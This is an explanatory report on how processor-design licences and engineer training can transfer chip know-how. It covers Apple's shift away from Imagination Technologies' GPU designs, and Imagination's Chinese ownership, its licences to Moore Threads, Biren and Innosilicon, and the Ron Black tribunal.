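# Chip design licences and training programmes as channels for technology transfer

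## How chip design licences and training pass on knowledge

A chip design licence is a contract that lets one company use another's processor design in its own chips. Designing a modern processor takes a large team years, so most firms that need one would rather pay for a design than create their own. Arm, a British company whose designs are in most of the world's smartphones, is the best-known seller. Imagination Technologies, also British, licenses designs for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel and are used for graphics and artificial intelligence.

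An ordinary licence lets the customer use a design and little more. Under broader deals, the licensor may also hand over the processor's human-readable code, allow the customer to alter it, and send its own engineers to explain how the design works and why they built it that way. With enough of this help, the customer gains the ability to design processors itself. Imagination sold licences to three Chinese GPU companies, Moore Threads, Biren and Innosilicon. A former employee alleges that those deals passed on the company's know-how, which Imagination denies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU designers received key technologies from British company Imagination Technology*.

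Governments take an interest because such chips are programmable and have many uses. In evidence for the Foreign Affairs Committee's *The FCO’s role in blocking foreign asset stripping in the UK* (2020), Sir Hossein Yassaie, a former chief executive of Imagination, told British MPs that the technology a driverless car uses to detect pedestrians and steer could also be used for military targeting.

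### From specification to working chip

Processor design starts with a specification of which commands the processor must carry out, how fast it must run, how much power it may draw and how much silicon it may occupy. The list of commands is called the instruction set. Programmers depend on it, but it determines almost nothing about the circuits, so two processors with quite different circuits can run the same programs.

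Architects then design those insides. They decide, for example, how many commands the processor should work on at once and how large its caches should be. Caches are small stores that keep recently used data nearby. Engineers write these decisions into a source design, which is code in a language such as Verilog that describes what the circuits do on each tick of the clock. Engineers call this code RTL, for register-transfer level.

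Engineers verify the design while it is being written. On a large processor, verification commonly takes more labour than writing the source design, because a mistake that reaches silicon can delay the chip by months and require a new set of manufacturing masks. The engineers build a reference model, a simpler program that computes the right answers. They run enormous numbers of tests on both the model and the source design, investigate every disagreement, and record which parts of the design the tests have reached. A big processor has far more possible states than anyone could test, so much of the skill is in guessing where the bugs are.

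Software tools next turn the source design into logic gates, and a layout team places and wires the gates for one manufacturing process. According to the reference site doc.surf, this stage ends with a check that the shapes obey the design rules of the foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) and a check that the layout matches the intended circuit. The foundry then makes the chip.

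A GPU is useless without a compiler, which translates programs into its instruction set, and a driver, through which the operating system sends it work and manages its memory. Both depend on details of the circuits, so a change to the hardware can require changes to this software.

Paul Williamson of Arm told a UK Parliament committee that Arm charges a licence fee for a design and then a royalty when a customer uses it in a product, and that it manufactures nothing itself. A customer that licenses a GPU design typically receives the source design or a layout, instructions for connecting it to the rest of a chip, enough tests to confirm that it was integrated correctly, and the compiler and driver. The licensor typically keeps its internal models, most of its tests and its records of failed ideas.

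### Four licences and one confusing name

Licences differ in which of these things change hands and in what the customer may do with them.

| Licence | What the customer receives | What it may change | Who verifies the processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished layout | A layout for one manufacturing process, with models for simulation | Nothing inside the block | The licensor |
| Source design, standard licence | RTL with some adjustable settings | The settings | The licensor; the customer checks the fit with its own chip |
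| Source design with the right to modify | Source code, often with tools and internal documents | The circuits, and sometimes the instructions | The customer, for whatever it alters |
| Instruction set only | The written specification | Everything except the instructions | The customer, entirely |

Actual price lists have more tiers than this. *The ARM Diaries, Part 1* (Shimpi, 2013) describes a range of Arm licences, starting with nearly free academic ones that prohibit selling the resulting design.

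The software firm Perforce rates source-code blocks as the most flexible kind, easy to modify and adapt. A customer with an ordinary licence may therefore already hold a file that its engineers could edit. But the contract prevents them from doing so, and it is hard to change a huge body of somebody else's code without breaking it. The processor company Codasip writes in *Architecture licenses for RISC-V Custom Compute* that under the standard licence for Arm and MIPS, two long-established processor families, the customer may use the source design and perhaps set a few options, but may not otherwise change it.

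The term "architectural licence" is confusing because people in the industry use it both for a licence to the instruction set alone and for a licence to source code with the right to modify it. Codasip uses it in both senses. Its glossary entry, *Architecture license*, defines the term as permission to use an instruction set. The customer designs and verifies its own circuits, which must comply with that instruction set. Codasip's blog uses the same name for one of the company's products, which gives the customer the source code of a finished processor and the right to change both the circuits and the instructions.

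The two deals have nearly opposite implications for knowledge transfer. A company that licenses only an instruction set receives a specification of the instructions its processor must carry out. It learns almost nothing from the licensor about how to build the processor and must already employ people who can, so the licence is evidence of skill the company already had. The circuits it designs are its own, and the licensor controls only the company's right to keep using the instruction set.

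A company that licenses source code with the right to modify it receives years of work in a form that its engineers can read, take apart and learn from. It can start with a much weaker team than it would otherwise need. Its products will still contain the licensor's code, so the licence terms will apply to them at least until the company has replaced all of that code.

A report that a company "holds an architectural licence" is therefore weak evidence of how much design work the company does itself. Accounts of Imagination's Chinese licences differ. Tom's Hardware takes the phrase to mean that the customer designs a GPU from scratch, while Jon Peddie Research's *Is Imagination Technologies China’s backdoor to AI tech?* describes customers who may ask for custom modifications to Imagination's designs. Imagination says that training helps customers carry out their own customisation, which fits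 altering an existing design better than designing one from scratch.

### An illustration: the wider memory connection

In a hypothetical case, a licensor's GPU fetches data over a connection 256 bits wide. It moves 32 bytes on each clock tick, and the clock ticks a billion times a second, so it fetches 32 gigabytes per second. A customer wants to run AI programs that need data faster, and asks for a 512-bit connection that carries 64 gigabytes per second.

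Doubling the wires is the easy part. Suppose that the memory takes 200 nanoseconds to answer a request, and that each request fetches 64 bytes. To keep the old connection busy, the GPU must have this much data on order at any moment:

32 gigabytes per second × 200 nanoseconds = 6,400 bytes, or 100 requests.

The new connection needs 200 requests in progress at once to stay busy. If the table that tracks them has only 128 entries, the customer will get about 41 gigabytes per second, and the expensive new wires will be idle for more than a third of the time. The table must therefore grow, but a larger table is slower to search, which may force a lower clock speed or a redesign of the whole unit. The cache must also accept data twice as fast, and the circuits that translate memory addresses must keep up.

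If the licensor's engineers make the change, they must give the customer:

- the signals and timing rules of the new connection, so that the customer can attach its own memory controller;
- figures for the speed, power and silicon area of the altered GPU;
- the altered design itself, as source or layout, with tests to confirm correct installation;
- a compiler and driver that match.

The customer also has to tell the licensor how quickly its memory responds and which programs matter to it, but it never needs to learn why the table had 128 entries.

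If the customer's engineers are to make the change, they need everything above and a good deal more:

- readable source code for the memory system, and the scripts that turn it into gates;
- an internal description of how the cache, the request table and the address circuits depend on one another;
- the reasons for the existing sizes, including the alternatives that the licensor tried and dropped;
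- the reference model and tests for those units, with an honest account of what the tests miss;
- source code for any part of the driver or compiler that assumes the old arrangement;
- somebody to ask.

That additional material is what a knowledge-transfer programme provides. In such a programme, the customer pays for training and documentation in which the licensor's engineers explain how a design works, why they made it that way and how to change it. But every item here concerns the memory system. A customer that wants only a wider connection does not need training on the arithmetic units, so a customer that pays for training on the whole GPU is buying something other than a wider connection.

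A licensor can customise a processor for a customer without teaching the customer how to do it. In 2016 the hardware site AnandTech described a new Arm licence under which Arm's own engineers alter a processor at a customer's request. Until then, a customer that needed a feature missing from Arm's processors had to take an architectural licence and develop its own circuits from scratch. Imagination calls training "necessary" for customers who do their own customisation, which is true, but the parties choose who will do that work when they write the contract.

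### Using, modifying and replicating

Using a design means putting it into a chip unaltered. This requires a team that can assemble the chip, documents on how to connect the design, and a support line. Modifying a design means changing part of it, which requires readable source code, an understanding of the affected units, and the means to verify the result. According to the former employee, Imagination's Chinese customers received lessons from senior architects and newly written internal documents in addition to the usual materials, which would have enabled them to do much more than use the designs.

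Replicating means producing a rival design that no longer needs the licensor's code. The company must understand the whole processor well enough to make every major design decision again for itself. It needs its own verification system, compiler and driver, and enough money to fund a large team for years. It must also avoid infringing the licensor's patents and copyright if it wants to sell in countries that enforce them.

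A company that quietly reuses licensed source code needs hardly any understanding of it. The company gets one generation of one product, with bugs it may not know how to fix, and a court's expert could compare its code line by line with the original.

In 2020, Ray Bingham told the Foreign Affairs Committee that copying Imagination's work from its licences was "very, very difficult" and that he knew of nobody who had succeeded. Bingham was the company's acting chief executive and a partner in the firm that owned it, so he had every reason to reassure the MPs. But Ron Black, the previous chief executive, who had left in a dispute with the owners, agreed with him on the narrow point that a customer who receives an ordinary licensed package finds it very hard to modify or improve the design.

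Black worried about what happens after a customer takes a licence. He declined to discuss Imagination, but described a sequence in the industry generally. The licence gives the customer the legal rights. The customer then asks for help with the source code, and pays for the code under a separate deal. Its engineers are not expert in that code, so they need training, which is a third transaction. Finally, the customer hires people who know critical parts of the design. The law may forbid them to use what they learned in their old jobs, but it is hard to know whether they do.

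Each step looks routine, and a reviewer who reads only the licence will see permission to use a design. The customer moves towards replicating the design through the other agreements and through hiring. Black concluded that rules cannot catch this because people design around them, and that only managers who look at what the customer really intends can stop it. He is too pessimistic about rules. A rule requiring the licensor to submit the licence, the source-code deal and the training deal together would expose three of his four steps, though not the hiring.

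### Why documents seldom suffice

Written material is often not enough to pass on knowledge of chip design, even though the product is itself a text. In the illustration, the source code shows that the request table has 128 entries but not whether 96 would have been enough, though an engineer may remember. Economists call this tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people hold but have not written down, and they have studied how companies manage to sell it.

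Know-how is awkward to sell by contract because a court can check that promised documents arrived, but nobody can easily check whether an engineer taught well. Arora (1996), in *Contracting for tacit knowledge*, argued that companies get round this by bundling know-how with complementary inputs. Contracts for those inputs are easier to enforce, and this supports the sale of the know-how. Arora tested the argument on Indian data, and the results implied that tied sales of inputs may make know-how contracts work better. The results also showed that patents were packaged with know-how, which Arora thought striking given the disputes at the time between rich and poor countries over intellectual property.

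The theory behind the patent result comes from *Licensing Tacit Knowledge* (Arora, 1995). The paper uses a principal-agent model, in which one party relies on another whose effort it cannot fully observe, to show that a simple contract between unrelated companies can transfer know-how. The contract works because know-how and patents are complements, meaning each is worth more with the other. A customer cannot hand back what it has learned, but if that knowledge is worth little without the patent rights, the customer has a reason to keep paying for both.

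In a chip deal, the licensor has leverage like that of a patent holder because it controls driver updates, the next generation of the processor and the right to ship products that contain the licensed source design. A customer that still needs these has a reason to honour the contract, including any clause about who may use the chips. Training weakens this leverage because the customer's engineers learn to do work that the licensor could otherwise withhold.

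Mendi (2007), in *Contractual Implications of International Trade in Tacit Knowledge*, looked for similar patterns in Spain, where companies that imported technology had to report the terms to the Ministry of Industry. The ministry had 5,168 forms from 1991. Mendi had two weeks to copy forms by hand from randomly chosen boxes, and got 165 usable contracts. Contracts that included know-how were much more likely to include technical assistance, meaning help from the licensor's own staff, while contracts that included a patent were less likely to include it. Unlike Arora, Mendi rarely found patents and know-how in the same contract (17 of 165).

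Mendi also found that, among unrelated companies that had agreed on no technical assistance, each further year of contract length raised the likelihood of a know-how transfer by 7.7%. Where the licensor did provide assistance, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Mendi's interpretation is that both sides of a know-how deal are tempted to cheat, since the licensor may teach less than its best and the licensee may stop paying once it has learned. On this view, a long relationship discourages cheating, as does assistance, because a licensor that has committed expensive staff has shown that it means to deliver.

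Mendi also offers a more mundane explanation, that personal contact is how people pass on unwritten knowledge. This explanation matters more for chip licences. Whatever the motive, a contract that includes assistance from the licensor's engineers is a better sign that know-how is being transferred than a contract that lists patents.

The form of payment may also indicate whose knowledge matters most in a licence. *Tacit Knowledge and the Structure of License Contracts*, a study of biomedical licences, summarises the standard models. In these models, a contract should rely more on royalties when the inventor's tacit knowledge matters most, so that the inventor earns more if the product succeeds, and more on upfront payment when the developer's knowledge is critical.

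None of these studies is about processors, and the Spanish sample is small and mixes farming with chemicals and services. But people from the chip industry describe their own companies in the same way, though they disagree about much else. Bingham told MPs that Imagination's assets "reside in the engineers". Six years later, Black spoke of "35 years of institutional knowledge" at the company, in evidence for the Business and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026).

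How much a customer learns also depends on what its engineers already know. Arora's later survey, *Intellectual Property Rights and the International Transfer of Technology*, calls this absorptive capacity, the recipient's ability to evaluate a technology and use it effectively. In the Spanish contracts, know-how went more often to companies in the licensor's own industry, as one would expect if recipients need prior knowledge of the field. Basant and Chandra (1996), in *Conceptualizing Strategies for Technology Development*, described weaker absorption in India, where firms had in the past failed to build on technology they acquired through licences, and the contracts often supplied too little knowledge about the product. The same two years of training could enable experienced GPU engineers to compete with the licensor but leave novices still dependent on it.

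The contract alone cannot show how much knowledge was transferred, and the price can't either, since a high fee may reflect a strong bargaining position. Arora's survey suggests that an increase in the recipient's own technical activity afterwards is better evidence, and that new products are better still.

### Contract terms, export controls and investment screening

Three kinds of control apply to such deals. Contract terms are promises that the licensor writes into the licence. Imagination, for example, says its contracts ban military use, according to Jon Peddie Research. Export controls require a company to get government permission before it sends listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, and end-use controls extend that requirement to unlisted items because of what the recipient will do with them. Under investment screening, a government reviews purchases of companies or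 assets on national security grounds. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) does this in the United States, and ministers do it in Britain under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Aline Doussin, a trade lawyer, described export controls and investment screening to the Business and Trade Committee as separate tools. A transfer of knowledge can fall under one but not the other. For example, a British engineer who teaches a foreign customer may be exporting technology even though no company has changed hands, and a foreign buyer can acquire the engineer's employer without any files leaving the country at the time.

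## Apple's licence from Imagination and its move to its own GPU

Apple used Imagination's GPU designs for about a decade and became the company's largest customer before replacing the designs with its own. The former employee who described the later Chinese licences says that Apple was the only earlier customer to receive the same kind of direct teaching.

### What the licence covered

Apple began working with Imagination in 2007, the year of the first iPhone. Imagination's PowerVR GPU designs became the basis of the graphics in Apple's phones, tablets, iPods, TV boxes and watches, according to Imagination Technologies' 2017 notice to investors, *Discussions with Apple regarding license agreement*. Apple also bought shares in Imagination and by 2016 was reportedly its third-largest shareholder, according to Business Insider's *One of Apple's most important technology partners is suffering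 a brain drain*.

In February 2014 Apple and Imagination Technologies extended their licence. Imagination Technologies (2014) told investors that Apple would have access to its current and future PowerVR graphics and video designs, and in return would pay continuing licence fees plus royalties on the chips it shipped containing them. Imagination's shares rose 20% that day, though the company did not disclose how long the extension would last (Electronics360, *Apple Extends Imagination Graphics License Deal*, 2014).

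Imagination did not tell investors whether Apple could alter the designs, but there are signs that it could. Apple later said that the contract had a clause lowering the royalty if Apple used less of Imagination's technology, and that it had invoked this clause in 2016, as Clarke reported in *Apple piles trouble on Imagination*. Such a clause would be useful to a customer that replaced only some parts of a GPU, but it might also have covered something simpler, such as dropping the video designs and keeping the graphics.

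### Replacing the GPU a part at a time

The chip analyst David Kanter gave a better reason to think Apple was altering the designs. In Real World Technologies' *A Look Inside Apple's Custom GPU for the iPhone*, he argued that Apple was already shipping a GPU that was largely its own. According to MacRumors' summary of his analysis in *Apple's Custom Mobile Chip Designs Gradually Expanding to Include Graphics Hardware* (2016), the change began with the A8 chip in the iPhone 6, which went on sale in 2014.

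Kanter divided a GPU into fixed-function hardware, a shader core and a driver. The fixed-function hardware does set jobs, such as working out which pixels a triangle covers. The shader core, the central part of the GPU, runs the programs that developers write. Kanter concluded that Apple had designed its own shader core and written its own driver and compiler, but still seemed to use some of Imagination's fixed-function hardware.

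To build a hybrid like this, Apple's engineers must have known a good deal about the internal design of the licensed PowerVR GPU. Their shader core would have had to accept work from Imagination's circuits and return results at the right moment and in the form those circuits expected.

Apple had never publicly documented its GPU, so Kanter inferred all this from public evidence. The lower royalty of 2016 fits his account well. He also judged the GPU to be world-class. The A9, which followed the A8, had the best score on nearly every mobile graphics benchmark, and its successor, the A10, was 40–50% faster.

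Apple had been hiring engineers for its own GPU for years, and it recruited elsewhere before it hired Imagination's staff. By early 2013 it had taken on a dozen former graphics engineers from the American chip company AMD, who worked near Orlando, according to AppleInsider's *One Apple GPU, one giant leap in graphics for iPhone 8*.

Apple's known senior hires from Imagination came later. Imagination's vice-president of hardware engineering joined Apple in October 2015, according to Business Insider. In March 2016 Apple confirmed it had discussed buying Imagination, but said it did not plan to make an offer. Imagination's chief operating officer, John Metcalfe, moved to Apple that July, as MacRumors' *Apple Poaches Imagination Technologies COO and Graphics Engineers After Passing On Acquisition* (2016) reported.

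Clarke (2017, *Apple hires group of UK GPU engineers*) used LinkedIn profiles to trace further hiring in the second half of 2016. Kanter cited a count of about 25 people for 2016. According to 9to5Mac, Apple also rented a 22,500-square-foot office for its own GPU team in St Albans, a few miles from Imagination's headquarters.

### The notice of 2017 and what it cost Imagination

On 3 April 2017 Imagination told investors that Apple intended to stop using its technology in new products within 15 months to two years, and would then owe no royalties on them. Apple had paid £60.7 million in the year to April 2016, and Imagination expected about £65 million for the following year. Apple's payments made up about half of Imagination's revenue, according to Reuters (2017). Imagination spent almost nothing to earn this money, so losing it would reduce profit by nearly the same amount.

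Morningstar reported that Imagination's shares fell by more than 70% at one point that morning and were down 63.8% at 97p at midday. Investors had valued the company at more than £2 billion in 2012. Fortune (2017) described the company's struggle since then to depend less on Apple. Imagination said it had half the market for high-end smartphones but only 7% for mid-priced ones.

In May 2017, Imagination started the dispute resolution procedure in the licence and announced that it would sell two of its other businesses, according to its *Year end trading update, Apple dispute resolution procedure*. In June it put the whole company up for sale, and Canyon Bridge, an investment firm using Chinese state money, bought it that autumn. Imagination's staff fell from 1,100 in 2016 to 804 in mid-2017, according to Tom's Hardware. Imagination had begun cutting jobs in March 2016, so Apple's notice cannot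 explain all of the fall.

The companies disagreed about when Apple gave its warning. The Loop's *Apple fires back at Imagination in dispute* (2017) quotes Apple as saying that it stopped accepting new designs in 2015 and told Imagination on 9 February 2017 that it expected to wind down the licence. Imagination's chief executive, Andrew Heath, said that Apple told the company at the end of March that it was "certain", according to MacRumors' *Apple Hits Back at Supplier Imagination for 'Inaccurate and Misleading' Statements* (2017). Both accounts could be true if Apple described a plan in February and confirmed it in March. The date mattered to shareholders because stock-exchange rules required Imagination to disclose such news at once.

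The more important date for knowledge transfer is 2015. If Apple took no new designs after that year, it could have learned about Imagination's newer work only from the people it hired or from continuing contact between the companies' engineers.

### Could Apple avoid Imagination's intellectual property?

In its April notice, Imagination argued that designing a new GPU architecture from scratch without infringing its rights would be "extremely challenging". It had asked for evidence that Apple could do this, but Apple had declined to provide any. Imagination also reserved its rights over what it called Apple's unauthorised use of its confidential information.

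Apple said it had been working on a separate, independent design to control its own products. In July it added that it needed "unique and differentiating" technology. That is a good reason to want its own GPU, but it does not show that the GPU was independent of Imagination's.

The dispute involved several legal rights, and independent design is a better defence to some claims than to others. A company that has not copied protected work or misused secrets is safe from claims of copyright infringement and breach of confidence. But it can infringe a patent even if it has never seen the patent holder's product, and it is generally no defence that its engineers had the idea themselves. Imagination's argument was therefore strongest on patents, but Imagination did not name any in the notice that Apple would need.

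Bingham, then Imagination's acting chief executive, told the Foreign Affairs Committee in 2020 that he would never say Apple had misappropriated the company's technology. He said Apple's view was that it had developed its GPU "in a clean-room context". In a clean-room project, engineers who have not seen the original design build a new one from a description of what it must do. This method can defeat a claim of copying, but not a patent claim.

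A clean room would also have been hard to maintain in a team that included former Imagination engineers, unless Apple kept them away from the relevant parts. Bingham's remark is weak evidence of how Apple worked, because he was passing on Apple's view and speaking about a customer that had just signed a new deal with his company.

Arm and Qualcomm had GPUs of their own, which weakens Imagination's argument because it shows that a company could design one without starting from PowerVR. But Apple's engineers had worked with PowerVR designs for years, so Imagination had more reason to suspect them of using what they had learned.

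In September 2017 Apple released the A11 chip and described its GPU as "all-new". The A10 was the last Apple chip acknowledged to contain PowerVR technology, according to eeNews Europe's *How much did Apple pay to settle with Imagination?*. But the A11 came out only five months after Imagination's announcement, well before the 15 months were up, so it may still have contained some of Imagination's technology.

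### The licence of January 2020

The dispute never reached a court. In September 2018 an Imagination spokesperson told eeNews Europe that there had been "no legal proceedings of any kind" and that Apple was still Imagination's largest customer. The publication guessed that Apple had already settled privately.

Bingham's later evidence makes that unlikely. He told MPs that Imagination had lost about half its revenue for a time, and that Ron Black, who became chief executive at the start of 2019, had restored the cash flow by renegotiating with Apple.

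Imagination Technologies announced the new agreement on 2 January 2020 in *Imagination and Apple Sign New Agreement* (2020). It replaced the 2014 licence and gave Apple access to "a wider range" of Imagination's intellectual property in exchange for licence fees. The main terms may have been settled some weeks earlier. Ron Black wrote in November 2019 that the Apple deal was significant enough to justify a separate bonus, according to Employment Tribunals' *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited and Others* (2026), a ruling on compensation for his dismissal.

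The Guardian put the deal's value at $330 million. Imagination did not give a figure in its announcement, nor did the tribunal when it assessed Black's lost bonus. Clarke, in *Apple able to use more Imagination IP under renewed deal*, estimated that the fees would probably total hundreds of millions of dollars over several years.

The Guardian's figure is plausible, though no company statement confirms it. The £65 million that Imagination expected from Apple that year was about $81 million at the April 2017 exchange rate, so $330 million would be roughly four years of payments at that level.

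The agreement left the 2017 dispute unresolved, and no court has decided whether Apple's GPU infringed Imagination's patents or whether Apple misused confidential information. Imagination did not say which technology the new licence covers, so Apple might be using Imagination's circuits, or only paying for the right to use patented ideas in its own. Imagination announced both fees and royalties in 2014 but mentioned only fees in 2020. This would fit a fixed-price patent licence, but the 2020 announcement is one sentence long and may omit details.

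The sums were small for Apple, so it might well have agreed to pay just to remove the risk of a lawsuit. Its agreement is therefore not an admission that Imagination was right. AppleInsider put Apple's payments for fiscal 2016 at less than $100 million, or less than 40 cents for each of the more than 250 million devices that used the technology. Those devices brought in over $157 billion.

### What made Apple independent

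If Kanter is right, Apple's first shader core was on sale about a year before the first known senior recruit arrived from Imagination, so those recruits cannot have designed it. The engineers from AMD could have helped. Even the A11's design was probably too far along by late 2016 for the newest arrivals to have shaped much of it. The hiring that drew most attention in Britain therefore probably did more for Apple's later GPUs than for its break with Imagination. However, LinkedIn profiles are an incomplete record, and Apple may have hired less prominent Imagination engineers earlier.

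The licence gave Apple a working GPU to sell every year while its engineers learned to replace the parts. If their shader core had been late, Apple could have shipped Imagination's instead. The royalty clause also gave Apple a discount for replacing Imagination's parts.

It is much harder to establish how much Imagination taught Apple. The claim that Imagination's senior architects taught Apple directly comes from one source, the unnamed former employee who spoke to UK-China Transparency, a British research organisation. Tom's Hardware's account of the claim does not give the dates or subjects of the lessons. The comparison with Apple covers only the teaching, not the newly written documents that the Chinese customers allegedly received.

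Imagination probably taught Apple some things, despite its general denial. Engineers who fit a new shader core into another company's GPU will have many questions that the manuals do not answer. Apple was well placed to get answers because it owned shares in Imagination and supplied half of its revenue.

Apple also had skills and money that few customers could match. It already designed its own main processors under an architectural licence from Arm, so it had people experienced in verifying complex designs and preparing them for manufacture. It could spread the cost of a GPU team over hundreds of millions of devices.

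Close access probably made Apple's move faster and safer, but Arm's example suggests that a capable company could have managed without it. A start-up with a small team and no finished product would depend far more on the licensed code and the lessons. Apple's success is poor evidence of what such a company could achieve with those alone.

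## Imagination's licences to Moore Threads, Biren and Innosilicon

The private equity firm Canyon Bridge bought Imagination in 2017 with money that came almost entirely from a Chinese state-owned company. From 2020 Imagination sold licences to Moore Threads, Biren and Innosilicon. Former employees say the licences came with enough training for the customers to reproduce Imagination's designs. Critics believe the Chinese investors wanted this outcome, while Imagination says it was doing ordinary business.

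### The 2017 purchase and the money behind it

Canyon Bridge paid £1.82 a share, which valued Imagination at about £550 million, according to Datenna's *The Acquisition*. That price was 47.4% above Imagination's share price on 21 June 2017.

Canyon Bridge bought Imagination in November 2017, as *Imagination Tech's Fate Hangs as Chinese Investors Assert Rights* (Dahad, 2020) reported. Some later articles, including Tom's Hardware's account of the licences, date the purchase to 2020, perhaps because a fight over Imagination's board put the owners in the news that year. Canyon Bridge had owned the company for more than two years when the alleged transfers began, but the wrong date makes the licences look like an immediate result of the takeover.

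The price Canyon Bridge paid for Imagination went to the company's shareholders, although Jon Peddie Research called the money an $800 million "infusion". In a 2020 letter to MPs, Canyon Bridge's three partners, Bingham, Kao and Kuo, put their support for the company itself at $50 million in interest-free loans.

Several organisations stand between Imagination and the Chinese government:

- Canyon Bridge Fund I, based in the Cayman Islands, owns Imagination.
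- Yitai Capital, a Hong Kong company, provided 99% of the fund's capital. Canyon Bridge provided the other 1% and manages the fund.
- China Venture Capital Fund Corporation owns all of Yitai.
- China Reform, a state investment company, owns 35.29% of China Venture Capital Fund Corporation and is its largest shareholder. An insurer, two China Construction Bank companies and a Shenzhen investment company own the rest.
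- The State Council, China's cabinet, owns China Reform.

China Reform's own share of the money is therefore about 35% (99% × 35.29%). Bingham, then Imagination's acting chief executive, first told the Foreign Affairs Committee that it was 99%, and Imagination later wrote to correct him. The correction matters less than it seems to because Datenna classes China Venture Capital Fund Corporation as state-owned, and Imagination's 2017 takeover documents described Yitai as a "Chinese state-owned enterprise".

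*How China's State Council Acquired British Semiconductor IP* (Zadro, Tebbitt and Burke, 2025) goes further and treats Imagination as the property of China Reform. Formally, that is wrong. In a private equity fund, the general partner makes the decisions, while limited partners put in money and have no formal say. Canyon Bridge was the general partner, and by May 2020 its three partners made up Imagination's entire board. Bingham told MPs that China Reform had no say in the company's governance or the choice of its managers.

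Black, who ran Imagination until April 2020, thinks the arrangement on paper meant little. He told the Business and Trade Committee that a normal fund has many investors and buys many companies, so no single investor can threaten the managers' income. This fund had one investor, and Imagination made up about 95% of what Canyon Bridge owned. Managers typically collect 2% of a fund each year. Black assumed a fund of $1 billion, which would pay three partners a total of $20 million a year (2% of the purchase price alone would be nearer $14 million). He said the investors would stop paying these fees "when they wanted something different".

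If Black is right about the fees, the investors did not need votes to influence Bingham's firm. Bingham conceded only that the firm listened to its investors, as any fund manager would.

### The meeting in Beijing

Canyon Bridge approached Black twice before he took the job. He knew that the US government had blocked its attempt to buy the American chip company Lattice Semiconductor because of the firm's Chinese backing. So he asked one of Canyon Bridge's partners, whom he had known for 20 years, whether China had any influence over the firm. The partner told him that the Chinese investor was passive.

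Black says he learned otherwise in 2019, when China Reform invited him to a Beijing teahouse late on a Sunday night. None of Canyon Bridge's partners was there, which he found strange because a chief executive does not normally meet a fund's investors without its managers. He told the BBC for *China's investment spree in UK gave it access to military-grade technology* that China Reform asked him to work for it directly, move Imagination's technology "from the heads of the British engineers to the Chinese engineers", and then lay off the British engineers, for which he would make a lot of money. Black refused because he believed the technology could and would have military uses.

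This account rests on Black's word. China Reform did not comment on it to the BBC. Canyon Bridge replied that it and its advisers alone had found and led the 2017 purchase, but did not address the alleged meeting two years later.

Black had a good reason for not telling the story when he first appeared before MPs, in May 2020. Asked about any effort to move Imagination's activities to China, he said his contract prevented him from answering, and Bingham, at the same hearing, said he lacked the authority to release him from it. Black's account to the BBC in November 2025 calls for caution because he had a very large claim against the company at the time. But when he repeated the account to Parliament in May 2026, the tribunal had already settled his compensation, so he had little money to gain from it.

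The request Black described differs from the later licences, even if his account is accurate. By his account, China Reform asked him to move Imagination's expertise to Chinese engineers and shed the British staff. The licences were contracts with separate companies, and Imagination kept its engineers in Britain. Black regards the licences as the same plan carried out by other means, which is possible, but the meeting does not prove it.

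### Four new directors

According to Bingham, China Reform began pressing for a closer role on Imagination's board in autumn 2019. It wanted four new directors, three of its own people and an Australian from outside the group. Together they would have outnumbered the three Canyon Bridge partners.

Black said the nominees had "no understanding of semiconductors". Bingham, who knew three of them, called them credible and said they had worked for companies such as Goldman Sachs, which is compatible with Black's description. China Reform's stated reason for the nominations was to help Imagination find customers in China. Bankers might have helped with that, but they were an odd choice if the aim was to get advice on GPUs.

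Black says he took his worries to his local MP, to another MP known for hawkish views on China and to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and that none of them did anything. He and other senior managers resigned on 6 April 2020. John Rayfield, the chief technical officer, told MPs that he left for a commercial reason, because he thought a company with those directors would struggle to sell designs in the United States. According to Computing's *UK chip designer denies accusations of AI technology transfers to China*, Steve Evans, the chief product officer, wrote that he would not stay at a company "effectively controlled by the Chinese government".

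The next day the Foreign Affairs Committee (2020) opened an inquiry and wrote to Black about the nominations. Ministers objected too, and China Reform withdrew the names. The committee's chairman said the withdrawal came about 24 hours before the board was due to meet, but Bingham did not confirm the timing.

Bingham presented the withdrawal as proof that Canyon Bridge was "fully in charge", but his own evidence makes this hard to accept. He said that the initiative came from China Reform, which had "strongly encouraged" the appointments, and that people inside the company had raised concerns before the news leaked. Yet the proposal was not dropped for months, until the government and the press became involved. The episode shows that China Reform would give way to public pressure from Britain, but it is much weaker evidence that three fund managers could have refused their only large investor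 by themselves.

### What the employment tribunal found

Black's resignation lasted a few days at most. Bingham agreed orally that he could withdraw it, and the company told staff that it was "business as usual". Black then spent 7 and 8 April trying to get the agreement in writing, while the directors reconsidered. They dismissed him on 10 April.

Black sued, and an employment tribunal ruled in his favour in December 2024. It found that the directors had dismissed him over protected disclosures about moving to China and about Peter Kuo, one of the Canyon Bridge partners on the board, according to Flaherty's *Imagination CEO to retire, China tribunal reports*. A protected disclosure is a report of suspected wrongdoing that British law forbids employers to punish. The worker must reasonably believe that the information points to wrongdoing, but need not be right. The ruling therefore vindicates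 Black as a whistleblower without establishing that China Reform planned to take Imagination's technology.

The tribunal put Black's share of the blame at 20% in its reasoning on compensation, *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited and Others Reasons* (Employment Tribunals, 2026). The secondary reasons for his dismissal were that he had co-ordinated the managers' resignations and brought bad publicity and outside scrutiny on the company. The judges also thought he had fallen out with the directors so badly that he would have gone within six months anyway.

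This last finding explains the small award. Black told MPs that his statement of loss came to $257 million. *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited others 3307544.2020 Remedy Judgment* (Employment Tribunals, 2026) awarded him $1,997,257, less than 1% of that. The judges counted only six months of losses, plus notice pay and part of a bonus. The sum would have been smaller if the directors had followed any disciplinary procedure, but they held no investigation or hearing and refused him an appeal.

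Black did not oppose doing business in China. The tribunal found that he had been willing to license more basic technology there, and Bingham told MPs that Imagination had begun to build up its Chinese sales and engineering support under Black's leadership. Bingham also said that core research might one day have moved to China under a plan Black was developing. The quarrel was over which technology to share and who would decide.

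Bingham had been ready to keep Black, but the tribunal also found that he went along with the other directors in dismissing him, partly to keep the board united and partly "due to pressure from China Reform". Dismissing a chief executive is clearly a board decision. But on 5 May 2020, less than a month after the dismissal, Bingham told MPs he knew of no case in which the Chinese investors had intervened in management or board decisions.

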